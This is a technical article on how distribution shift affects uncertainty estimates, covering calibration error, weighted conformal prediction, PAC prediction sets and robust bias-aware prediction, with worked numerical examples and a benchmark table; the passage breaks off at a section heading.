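# Uncertainty Estimates Under Distribution Shift: Model Auditing, Active Learning and Safe Control

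## Distribution shift and what it does to uncertainty estimates

Machine-learning models are trained on labelled examples and then used on examples whose labels are unknown. Distribution shift is any systematic difference between those two sets of examples. Many models give each prediction an uncertainty estimate, such as a probability that the predicted label is right or an interval meant to contain the true value. People use these estimates to decide whether to trust a model (auditing), which unlabelled examples are worth paying an expert to label (active learning), and which actions an automatic controller can take while staying within the states its designers consider safe (safe control). But the uncertainty estimates come from the same data as the predictions, so both can be wrong when the data change, often without any outward sign.

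### Kinds of shift

In this section, x is an input, y is its label, p is the source distribution (where the labelled data came from) and q is the target distribution (where people will use the model). The joint distribution p(x, y) equals p(x) · p(y | x), and either factor can differ in q.

Under covariate shift, inputs occur with different frequencies in the source p and the target q, so p(x) ≠ q(x), but the relation of label to input stays the same, p(y | x) = q(y | x). Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this "individual selection bias" in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, and list changes in image style and clinical conditions among its causes. The central quantity is the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more common an input is in the target than in the source. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise chairs in photographs and is then used on paintings.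 A painted chair is still a chair, so the label relation holds. But if the source contained no paintings, p(x) is zero for the painted chairs and the ratio is infinite. Much of the evidence depends on whether source and target overlap.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. For example, as a gas sensor ages, the same electrical reading comes to correspond to a different concentration. In label shift, the label frequencies change. The usual definition holds p(x | y) fixed, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disease given the symptoms then rises, so label shift generally isn't covariate shift, and it needs its own correction.

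Most of these changes come from the world, such as new seasons, new hospitals or worn hardware, but some result from how the system selects data or acts. Liu and colleagues discuss a simple case, data pruning, in which a rule S(x) keeps some training examples and drops the rest. The kept inputs follow p(x | S = 1) instead of p(x), so pruning creates a covariate shift. An active learner causes a similar shift, called feedback covariate shift, when it picks its next inputs based on the data it already has. A new control policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, causes policy-induced shift by sending the controlled system into states that the old policy rarely visited. One advantage of these shifts is that the designers can often write down the selection rule, which they can't do for a change in the weather.

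### What the numbers are supposed to mean

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the predictions to which it gives confidence c, a fraction c turn out to be right, for every c. The standard measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the fraction correct, and averages the gaps by bin size:

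ECE = Σₛ (nₛ/N) · |accₛ − confₛ|

where nₛ is the number of predictions in bin s. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. The figure depends on where one draws the bins, and it ignores whether the predictions carry any information. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model which returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated and useless. Careful studies therefore also report the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label that occurred, which a forecaster minimises in expectation only by giving the true probabilities.

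For intervals, the corresponding notion is coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true label, with a target level of 1 − α. Marginal coverage is the average over all inputs. Conditional coverage requires the same level at each input, or at least within each group of inputs. A method can have 95% marginal coverage by covering 100% of cases in the easy half of the data and only 90% in the hard half.

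Uncertainty also has two sources, noise in the world and the learner's lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines each part precisely. Suppose a learner has several plausible predictive distributions and predicts with their average. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of that prediction under these distributions. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the true distribution were known, and reducible (epistemic) uncertainty is the difference. For example, suppose two equally plausible models answer a yes-or-no question. If one gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, the average is 50%, and the total uncertainty under logarithmic loss is 1 bit. Knowing which model was right would leave 0.47 bits, so 0.53 bits are reducible. If both models give 50%, the total is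 again 1 bit, but more data will not reduce it.

The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is only as reliable as the set of plausible models, though. If all the models make the same wrong prediction on an unfamiliar input, the measured reducible uncertainty is zero.

### The ordinary estimators

Softmax confidence is the uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation. A neural classifier produces one raw score per class. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores, and the largest result is the confidence. Temperature scaling first divides the raw scores by a constant T, chosen on held-out source data so that the probabilities fit that data better. Neither softmax nor temperature scaling measures how far an input lies from the training data.

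An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that start from different random weights, and uses their disagreement as a proxy for reducible uncertainty. A Gaussian process defines a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel sets how quickly the correlation between two function values decays as their inputs move apart. Far from the data, the process's prediction typically returns to the prior and its interval widens.

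### A calibrated model that fails while no label relation changes

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every prediction. Group A makes up 80% of the source data, and the model gets 95% of it right. Group B makes up the other 20%, and the model gets 70% of it right. Accuracy on the source data is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, so the model is calibrated there and its ECE is zero.

Suppose A now falls to 30% of the cases and B rises to 70%, with the inputs within each group unchanged. The model is as accurate as before on each group, but its overall accuracy becomes 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.775. Its stated confidence is still 90%, so the ECE is 0.125.

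The model was already miscalibrated within each group on the source. Its confidence was five points too low in A and twenty points too high in B, but these errors cancel when 80% of the data comes from A and 20% from B. By the same arithmetic, intervals can have 90% marginal coverage but only 70% coverage in the worst group. A model that gave 95% confidence on A and 70% on B would stay calibrated under any mix of the two.

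We can calculate the new accuracy without target labels by weighting the source results by the density ratio, which is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for A and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for B. This gives 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.70 = 0.775. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, gives two conditions for this method: the relation between inputs and labels must not change, and the source must cover everything that occurs in the target. If accuracy on B also drops to 50%, the true accuracy is 0.635, but the weighted estimate stays at 0.775. If the target includes a group C that is absent from the source, the weight for C is undefined because its density ratio has a zero denominator.

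### Image classifiers, 2019 and since

Ovadia and colleagues ran what they believed was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. In the image experiments, they trained networks on clean pictures from the standard datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test pictures in 16 ways at five strengths. Across the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the median ECE was 0.127 for plain softmax confidence, 0.049 after temperature scaling and 0.037 for an ensemble of ten networks. The 75th percentiles for the same three methods were 0.288, 0.180 and 0.110 on CIFAR-10, and 0.164, 0.129 and 0.053 on ImageNet. Temperature scaling thus helped most where the shift was mild. Larger single networks did not match the ensembles, so extra capacity doesn't explain the ensembles' lead. An ensemble of five networks was enough for most of the gain.

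The lead did not hold on advertising data, where the team scrambled categorical features at random. Median ECE was 0.097 for the unmodified model, 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.113 after temperature scaling, which worsened calibration.

Artificial blur does not closely resemble the effect of a new hospital scanner, and later work has used more realistic shifts. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with changes of scanner, tissue stain, population and location. Ensembles again improved calibration. Classifiers that started from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Adding a few unrelated texture photographs to the calibration data also helped single models. But better calibration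 under shift often came with worse calibration on the source data.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) complicates the 2019 findings. The current image models it tested tended to be underconfident on source data, and their ECE fell under shift, while older models got worse. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly offset the initial underconfidence. This looks like the cancellation in the two-group example, but in a favourable direction, and a larger shift could presumably make the models overconfident. Other recent results are worse. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncalibrated models moved from ImageNet photographs to sketches had ECEs above 55%, which the paper's method often brought below 15%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for geospatial imagery. Temperature scaling barely changed one model's ECE under cloud corruption (0.400 before, 0.403 after),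 because the temperature was fitted only on clean images. A Gaussian-process output layer did better in the same tests, roughly halving overconfidence under heavy cloud at comparable accuracy.

### Engineering predictions under graded shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) studies regression, where the model predicts a number and the uncertainty estimate is an interval. It uses seven public engineering datasets, each with a shift variable that has a physical meaning, such as the age of a concrete specimen, the air temperature at a power plant or the speed of a ship. Its "shift ladder" has three levels. The lowest is an ordinary random split. Under soft shift, the source and target data generally cover the same range, but more of the target data lie towards one end. Under hard shift,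 the target range begins where the source range ends. For example, a model trained on younger concrete is tested on specimens older than 28 days.

At the highest level of shift, two datasets differ from the others because they show concept shift. Their inputs largely overlap with the source inputs, but the relation between input and label changes. In one dataset, turbofan engines develop a new kind of fault, and in the other, an air-quality sensor's readings go from autumn into winter.

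Lawal and colleagues tuned twelve methods on source data alone, as an engineer would have to before deployment, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They set a target of 95% coverage for all intervals. The table shows mean coverage over the datasets for seven of the methods, with interval width as a share of the label's full range. NGBoost and the quantile forest build their intervals from decision trees. The conformal methods widen a model's interval by an amount learned from the model's errors on held-out data.

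| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
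| Weighted conformal (answered cases only) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Under soft shift, average coverage looks tolerable, but coverage in the worst groups does not. On three of the datasets, the groups are bands of the shift variable, so the worst group tends to be the one furthest from the source. Under hard shift, mean coverage for the eleven methods that always answer fell to between 0.40 and 0.75, and on the five extrapolation datasets alone it averaged 0.46. A test found no differences in the methods' ranking there (p = 0.63), though with seven datasets it could have detected only large ones.

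The methods fail in different ways. Decision trees predict a constant beyond the last value at which they split. In the building-energy data, the source stops at 25% glazing and the target has 40%. Observed heating load at 40% averages 25.4 kWh per square metre, but the quantile forest still predicts 22.8, the value it learned at 25%. Its uncertainty band also stays near the values learned at 25%, and the tree-based methods covered between 2% and 4% of the targets.

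A Gaussian process's intervals do widen under shift, but how much depends on the kernel. On ship-propulsion data, the default kernel's intervals covered every target point but were about twice as wide as the label's whole range. Switching to the kernel that performed best on source validation cut coverage to 0.80. On the energy data, changing the kernel in the same way raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48. No one could have predicted from source data whether coverage would rise or fall. Across all the tuned methods, gains on source validation had almost no correlation (0.04) with gains under hard shift.

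Ensembles were better at predicting which errors would be larger than at predicting how large they would be. The width of their intervals still had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of their errors across datasets, but the intervals covered only 60% of the targets.

Weighted conformal prediction, which reweights the held-out errors by an estimated density ratio, looks best in the table because it can abstain. It abstained on 98% of cases in the extrapolation datasets, which is probably the right response where the source data hold no information. But abstaining doesn't make the remaining answers safe. On the concrete dataset, it answered about eight cases per run and covered the true value in 67% of them. Under soft shift it still abstained often on the small datasets, and exact weights did not help because the limit was the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted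 points that would give the same precision as the weighted sample.

The always-answering methods averaged 0.81 on the two concept-shift datasets, but this is thin evidence that concept shift is the milder problem. On the turbofan data, the split conformal intervals already spanned two-thirds of the label's range before any shift, so they could absorb large errors. Lawal and colleagues present the air-quality sensor as a shift that a check on the inputs cannot detect, but the effective sample size there fell from 579 to 33. The winter inputs must therefore have looked rather different from the earlier ones, so this is not a clean case of concept shift. An input check still cannot reveal the change in how the label depends on the inputs. In one run that followed the sensor month by month, the Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% of hours from December to March, compared with at least 93% of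 held-out hours from before December.

The benchmark uses one shift variable and one threshold per dataset, and three of the seven datasets come from simulators. It also leaves out simple recalibration of the ensembles, which might have recovered some of their coverage. The percentages will surely differ on other datasets. The collapse under extrapolation is more likely to recur, because it results from missing data rather than a weakness of any one method.

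### What each decision needs

An auditor wants the true error rate on the target more than an estimate that distinguishes one case from another. The model that is 90% confident on every input does not distinguish between cases at all, but an auditor can still get the correct 77.5% by reweighting its source results.

A rule for choosing which examples to label must rank the most useful ones first, but its scores can be badly off in scale. An ensemble whose 95% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time might still work, provided its ranking reflects how much the model would learn from each label and not just noise. Experiments by Hofman and colleagues suggest that active learning and abstention work best with different scores, although the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats active learning as a further use of the scores that people already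 threshold for abstention. In the experiments, total uncertainty, measured with the same loss as the task, gave the best ordering for abstention. For active learning on small image datasets, the best score was disagreement about which label is most likely. If two models give "yes" probabilities of 60% and 90%, the reducible uncertainty under logarithmic loss is 0.09 bits, but the disagreement score is zero because both models predict "yes".

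A controller needs an error bound that holds in the states its actions will lead to, even if the source data contained no such states. The bound must also be narrow enough to act on. The Gaussian process whose intervals covered every point of the ship data would meet the first requirement, but those intervals were twice as wide as the label's possible range, so a controller using them could show almost no action to be safe.

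## Prediction intervals from reweighted data

In the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, weighted conformal prediction had the best coverage under hard shift, but mostly by returning infinite intervals. Both results follow from one formula in conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's errors on held-out labelled data into intervals with guaranteed coverage. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the approach in the 1990s. These methods treat the model as a black box, so a poor model gets wide intervals but the same guarantee.

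### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the labelled data, then leave it unchanged.
2. On the other part, the calibration set of n examples, compute a nonconformity score for each example. This is a number saying how badly the label fits the prediction, such as the absolute error.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite.
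4. For a new input, give the interval from the prediction minus the threshold to the prediction plus the threshold.

Suppose α = 0.2 and the nine calibration errors are the integers from 1 to 9. Then k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, so every interval has a half-width of 8.

The guarantee comes from exchangeability, the property that reordering the data does not change their joint distribution. If all ten examples are exchangeable, the new example's unknown error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true label when this error is among the eight smallest, which has a probability of 8/10. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

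The formula uses n + 1 because the new error is ranked along with the n existing ones. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with ten errors and a target of 90%. The rule above picks the tenth smallest error, which covers 10/11 of new cases, or 91%. Using n instead would pick the ninth, which covers only 9/11, or 82%.

An equivalent definition of the threshold assigns probability 1/(n + 1) to each calibration error and the remaining 1/(n + 1) to infinity, because the new error could be arbitrarily large. The threshold is the smallest value at which the cumulative probability reaches 1 − α. This definition still works when the probabilities are unequal.

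### Weighting by the density ratio

Under covariate shift, the new example comes from a different distribution, so its error is no longer equally likely to have each rank. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) worked out the correct probabilities in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. If n source examples are shuffled together with one target example, the probability that example i is the target one is proportional to the density ratio w(xᵢ) = q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ). This is because, if example i is the target one, the joint density of the inputs is q(xᵢ) times p(xⱼ) for each of the others. Dividing by the product of all the p(xⱼ), which is the same for every i, leaves w(xᵢ). The label densities are also the same for every i, because the relation of label to input has not changed.

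For a new input x, calibration error i thus gets the weight

w(Xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(Xⱼ) + w(x))

and the leftover, w(x) / (Σⱼ w(Xⱼ) + w(x)), goes to infinity. The threshold is again the point where the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. Multiplying every ratio by the same constant changes nothing, so it is enough to know the ratio up to a constant.

Suppose that in the example with nine errors, the inputs that produced errors 1 to 6 are half as common in the target as in the source (w = 0.5), and those that produced errors 7 to 9 are twice as common (w = 2). The calibration weights add up to 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 = 9.

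| Calibration weights | Test weight w(x) | Total weight | 80% of total | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 on errors 1–6, 2 on errors 7–9 | 2 | 11 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 0.5 on errors 1–6, 2 on errors 7–9 | 4 | 13 | 10.4 | Infinite |

In the second row, the accumulated weight is 7 at error 8 and 9 at error 9, so the threshold is 9. In the third row, the nine errors have a total weight of 9, less than the required 10.4, so the interval is infinite. In general, the interval is finite only if w(x) is at most α/(1 − α) times the sum of the calibration weights, which here is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25.

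### Is an infinite interval a virtue?

An infinite interval means that inputs like x are so much more common in the target than in the calibration data that the observed errors cannot support a bound at the chosen level. In the third row, the observed errors carry only 69% of the weight, so even the largest of them cannot be an 80% bound. An infinite interval is better than a finite one that the data do not support, and the share of infinite intervals is itself useful to an auditor.

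But an infinite interval counts as a success under the guarantee, since it always contains the label. If half of the target inputs get infinite intervals, the finite ones need to contain the label only 60% of the time for average coverage to be 80%. This is consistent with the poor coverage of the few finite intervals on the concrete data. The guarantee doesn't apply to the finite intervals alone, so a report on the method should give their coverage separately.

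Whether the method returns an infinite interval also depends entirely on the density ratio. Inputs that are rare enough in the source get infinite intervals even if their labels are easy to predict. If an estimated ratio is too small in some region, the method can return a finite interval there when it should have returned an infinite one.

A common shortcut leaves out w(x) and normalises the calibration weights alone. All target inputs then share one finite threshold, which is 9 in the example, but the exact guarantee no longer holds. Pournaderi proves that the difference in coverage shrinks faster than 1/√n, provided the squared density ratio has a finite average over the source. The shortcut should therefore do little harm when the calibration set is large and the shift is mild. However, it also removes the warning, which is most needed when the calibration set is small.

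### What the reweighted labels are worth

Uneven weights make a sample less informative, because a few examples dominate the result. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σᵢ w(Xᵢ))² / Σᵢ w(Xᵢ)²

The nine weighted errors above are worth 9²/13.5 = 6 equally weighted ones. In the two-group population, 100 source labels include 80 from group A with a weight of 0.375 each and 20 from group B with a weight of 3.5 each. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 256.25, so the labels are worth 10,000/256.25, or about 39, equally weighted ones. Most of this reduction comes from group B, whose 20 labels have 70% of the total weight.

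Tibshirani and colleagues call the formula a heuristic, but it did well in their experiment on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and drew a shifted test set from the rest by favouring certain inputs. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary split conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, while weighted intervals with the exact ratio covered 90.8%. Coverage of the weighted intervals varied more from split to split than coverage without a shift. When the team ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only n_eff calibration points, the spread in coverage was nearly the same as for the weighted intervals.

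But the formula doesn't account for where the large errors fall. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target. The ratio is about 21 inside the subgroup and 0.99 outside it. By the formula, 1,000 calibration examples count as about 830. But if the intervals fail mainly in the subgroup, the few examples from it matter much more. Under Pournaderi's bound for 95% intervals, which accounts for this, the 1,000 examples count as about 190, compared with 48 under a bound based only on the largest ratio.

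Choosing the threshold differently would not remove the loss. The same preprint proves that for any covariate shift and any way of setting the threshold, there are some errors for which coverage varies by an amount of order √(K²α(1 − α)/n), where K² is the average of the squared ratio over the source. For large samples, the effective sample size is n/K².

### First premise: the source covers the target

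The proof, like the reweighted accuracy estimate, requires that any input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. *JAWS* (2022), which applies density-ratio weights to a related conformal method, makes the same assumption.

Near-violations are harder to notice. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) constructs a case where a small part of the target comes from a tiny corner of the input space. If the corner supplies 5% of the target but only 0.001% of the source, the ratio there is about 5,000. About 99 out of 100 calibration sets with 1,000 examples each contain nothing from the corner. The remaining one contains an example that outweighs the other 999 together. With the paper's score, which is smallest in the corner, coverage for that set falls from 95% to about 70%.

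Ordinary split conformal prediction would have lost at most five percentage points of coverage here, because its expected loss never exceeds the total variation distance between source and target. That distance is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any one event. So with an unlucky calibration set, weighting by the exact ratio can be worse than ignoring the shift.

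Pournaderi's limit theorem gives the condition under which this kind of instability becomes severe. The coverage error shrinks like 1/√n exactly when the average squared ratio is finite, however large the ratio is at individual points, and more slowly when that average is infinite. For one class of heavy-tailed shifts, the error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many labels instead of four.

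### Second premise: the density ratio is known

Outside simulations the ratio is rarely known, so people estimate it from unlabelled inputs. One method trains a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs and uses its odds as the estimate, meaning the estimated probability of "target" divided by that of "source". In the two-group example, with 100 inputs from each population, group A contains 30 target and 80 source inputs, so the odds are 30/80 = 0.375. The odds in group B are 70/20 = 3.5.

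Other estimators fit the ratio directly. Lawal and colleagues name two, uLSIF (unconstrained least-squares importance fitting) and KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure). Least-squares fitting chooses the function ŵ that minimises

½ · (average of ŵ² over source inputs) − (average of ŵ over target inputs).

The average of ŵ over the target equals the average of ŵ times the true ratio over the source. The expression therefore estimates half the mean squared error of ŵ, up to a constant, without using the true ratio's values.

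On the wing-section data, estimated ratios worked about as well as the exact ratio, with average coverage of 91.0% for both logistic regression and random forests. The test was easy because there were five inputs and the true ratio had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even so, the random forests sometimes gave much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases they estimated the probability of "target" as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

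*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) shows that intervals built with inaccurate weights still have coverage of at least 1 − α on the target those weights represent. On the real target, coverage can fall below 1 − α by at most the total variation distance between the two targets, a bound that *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) also derives for data with missing inputs. Suppose the estimated ratios are 0.5 for A and 3.0 for B instead of 0.375 and 3.5. These weights describe a target with 40% of cases in A, while the real one has 30%. The distance is ten points, so a 90% guarantee falls to 80%. Lei and Candès's 2021 bound, which Pournaderi expresses as half the average absolute error of the ratio over the source, also gives ten points.

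The actual loss is often smaller. If the intervals cover 95% of A and 70% of B, moving ten points of weight from B to A loses 2.5 points of coverage. The loss reaches the full ten points only if the intervals always succeed in A and always fail in B.

Wang and Goel stabilise the estimates by capping the ratio at c while fitting it. The cap prevents huge values where the target has many inputs and the source almost none, but it also gives those inputs too little weight. The missing weight is 1 minus the average capped ratio over the source. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it, and the method raises its coverage target by that amount. In one of their heavy-tailed examples, the missing weight is 1/(4c), so a cap of 10 raises a 90% target to 92.5%, while a cap of 1 would require an impossible 115%.

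An experiment tested the method on wildlife-camera photographs of 182 species, with the test cameras at new locations and a coverage target of 80%. Over 30 trials, ordinary split conformal intervals covered well under 80% on average. Weighted intervals averaged close to 80% with or without the cap, and the capped version varied least. However, caps of 40 and 80 led to significant undercoverage, which is hard to reconcile with the good average coverage without a cap. The guarantee also assumes that the true ratio belongs to the fitted family of functions, and the method cannot estimate how far this assumption is from being true.

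Pournaderi shows that estimating the ratio can also make coverage vary less than it does with the exact ratio, if the calibration inputs are part of the data used to fit it. The two-group population suggests why. Suppose a calibration set of 100 contains only 16 examples from B instead of the expected 20. The exact weights then give B 56/87.5 = 64% of the total weight, although it makes up 70% of the target. Weights estimated from the actual group counts give it the full 70%. The result applies to large samples and to ratio models with a fixed number of parameters, so it does not cover a flexible classifier on images. Measuring the variation by resampling also requires re-estimating the weights in each resample.

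### Third premise: the labels still mean the same

The label densities cancelled in the shuffling argument because they were the same for every candidate. Under concept shift they differ, so the weights are wrong even if the density ratio is perfect. Suppose the three inputs behind errors 7 to 9 would now produce errors of 10 to 12. The weighted half-width of 9 would cover none of them, but the inputs, weights and effective sample size would be unchanged.

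Label shift also breaks the premise, but a different set of weights can correct for it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recounts that Podkopaev and Ramdas adapted the method in 2021 by using the ratio of label frequencies instead of input frequencies. Real shifts often combine the two. The wildlife cameras at new locations presumably photograph a different mix of species as well as different backgrounds, in which case weighting by inputs corrects only part of the change.

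*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the target distribution must also be fixed independently of the labelled data. A learner that uses its past results to choose its next inputs breaks this condition, so it needs different weights.

### Guarantees for the calibration set at hand

The guarantees described so far are averages over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, but the user has only one. Even with no shift, about half of all large calibration sets produce intervals that cover slightly less than the target. Probably approximately correct (PAC) prediction sets have a stronger guarantee, that coverage is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Without a shift, a user with n calibration examples can get this guarantee by raising the target coverage by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 examples,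 a user who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can aim for 93.9%.

Park and colleagues extended this to covariate shift in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021). Their main method uses rejection sampling, keeping each calibration example with a probability equal to its density ratio divided by the largest ratio. The remaining examples are distributed like a sample from the target, so an exact binomial bound applies to them.

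The method shrinks the sample by discarding labeled examples. In the two-group population, it keeps every label from B and 10.7% of those from A, which leaves about 28.6 of 100 labels on average. Even if a prediction set misses none of the k remaining labels, we can conclude that it has 90% coverage with 95% confidence only when 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.05, which requires k to be at least 29. So 100 source labels are barely enough to get an informative prediction set. Two analysts with the same data can also get different sets, because the method chooses which examples to discard at random.

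To handle an uncertain ratio, Park and colleagues replace each weight with an interval that contains the true value with high probability. The algorithm then uses the threshold that gives the largest prediction set over all weights the intervals allow, as *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023), which adapts the method, explains. The guarantee holds without exact weights, but wide intervals lead to large sets. Label shift is the easier case because there is only one weight per class. Under covariate shift, every input can have a different weight, and confidence intervals for these weights require further assumptions, for example that the ratio is constant within known regions.

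*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) notes that work on label shift typically proves finite-sample coverage only when the weights are known, and has only large-sample results when they are estimated. Its own conformal sets have a finite-sample guarantee even with estimated weights, because they account for all the weights in a confidence region.

Pournaderi avoids random discarding by keeping all the calibration examples, weighting them and raising the coverage target by an explicit amount. The method still needs a large sample. With a largest ratio of 4, a coverage target of 95% and 95% confidence, the simplest version of the bound needs 9,600 calibration examples before it gives a prediction set smaller than the set of all possible labels. A sharper version needs 1,100.

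### Weights chosen in advance

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do without the density ratio. The user gives each calibration example a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, usually with higher weights for more recent examples. The new example gets a weight of 1, which goes to infinity as before. The method makes no assumption about what changed, so it also applies under concept shift. In exchange, coverage can fall below 1 − α by as much as

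Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped. For independent examples, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two examples.

Suppose 50 calibration examples are recent and come from the current distribution, while 50 older ones come from a distribution at a distance of 0.2 from it. With equal weights, the bound on lost coverage is 50 × 0.4/101, or about 20 percentage points. Reducing the older examples' weights to 0.1 lowers the bound to 5 × 0.4/56, or 3.6 points, but also reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 60.

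The distances are unknown in practice, so the user chooses weights based on a belief about how the data drift, and that belief can be rough. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted intervals stayed close to it. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that compares only the model's errors before and after the swap, so changes in inputs that the model ignores do not loosen it. If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights keep the full guarantee, unlike estimated density ratios.

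Fixed weights are a poor substitute for the density ratio under a known covariate shift. In the two-group population, all the source examples come from the same distribution, at a distance of 0.5 from the target, so there are no closer examples to weight more heavily. The bound based on that distance allows coverage to fall by about 75 percentage points. The only way to shrink the bound is to lower all the weights together, and if they are lowered to zero, the bound is also zero but every interval is infinite.

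## Worst-case prediction where labels are missing

Where source and target barely overlap, a weighted conformal method can return an infinite interval. A classifier trained on reweighted examples instead fits the few examples with large weights and often gives confident probabilities in regions with almost no labels. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, proposed an alternative, robust bias-aware prediction, which chooses the predictor that does best on the target against the worst label distribution consistent with the source data.

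### A game against the worst labels

The method assumes covariate shift, with source p, target q and density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) as before. A predictor h(y | x) gives each label a probability. Its logarithmic loss is −log h(y | x) for the label that occurs, again in bits.

Liu and Ziebart summarise the labelled data by the averages of some chosen features f(x, y), such as the share of "yes" labels. The constraint set G contains every label distribution g(y | x) that gives the same averages on the source inputs:

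E_p[f(x, y)] = c, with labels drawn from g

where c is the average in the labelled data. The robust predictor solves

min over h, max over g in G, of E_q[−log h(y | x)], with labels drawn from g.

This is a game in which an imagined opponent sees the predictor and then chooses labels consistent with the source averages. If the opponent chose g first, the best predictor would be h = g, and its loss would be the entropy of g, meaning its average uncertainty about the label. For logarithmic loss, the order of moves does not change the value of the game, so the solution is the member of G with the highest entropy on the target inputs.

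Solving this with one multiplier θ per constraint gives, at each input,

q(x) · log h(y | x) = p(x) · θ·f(x, y) + a term that does not depend on y.

Dividing by q(x) and normalising gives the predictor:

h(y | x) = exp(θ·f(x, y)/w(x)) / Σ exp(θ·f(x, y′)/w(x)), with the sum over all labels y′.

The dual problem is to choose the θ that maximises the log likelihood of the target labels. These labels are unavailable, but the objective's gradient is c minus the average of f under h on the source inputs, so source data are enough to find the optimum. The problem is convex, so gradient ascent reaches the global optimum.

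### The inverse ratio

The robust predictor multiplies the features by 1/w(x), the source-to-target ratio. Importance weighting, the standard training method for covariate shift, instead multiplies each example's loss by w(x). If an input is ten times as common in the target as in the source, importance weighting counts a labelled example of it ten times, while the robust predictor divides its score for that input by ten.

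With two labels, the predicted probabilities depend only on the margin, the difference between the labels' scores θ·f. The table shows the probability of the favoured label when the margin is 3 before scaling.

| Source-to-target ratio 1/w(x) | Scaled margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

This amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature w(x) for each input. For a given θ, the ratio changes the confidence but never which label is most probable. An input that never occurs in the source gets equal probabilities for all labels, so the method doesn't need the source to cover the target.

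The first row is less reassuring, because the predictor becomes more confident than the unscaled score would make it on inputs that are common in the source but rare in the target. It must be confident on some inputs to match the source averages, and confidence does the least harm where there are few target cases.

### Two groups again

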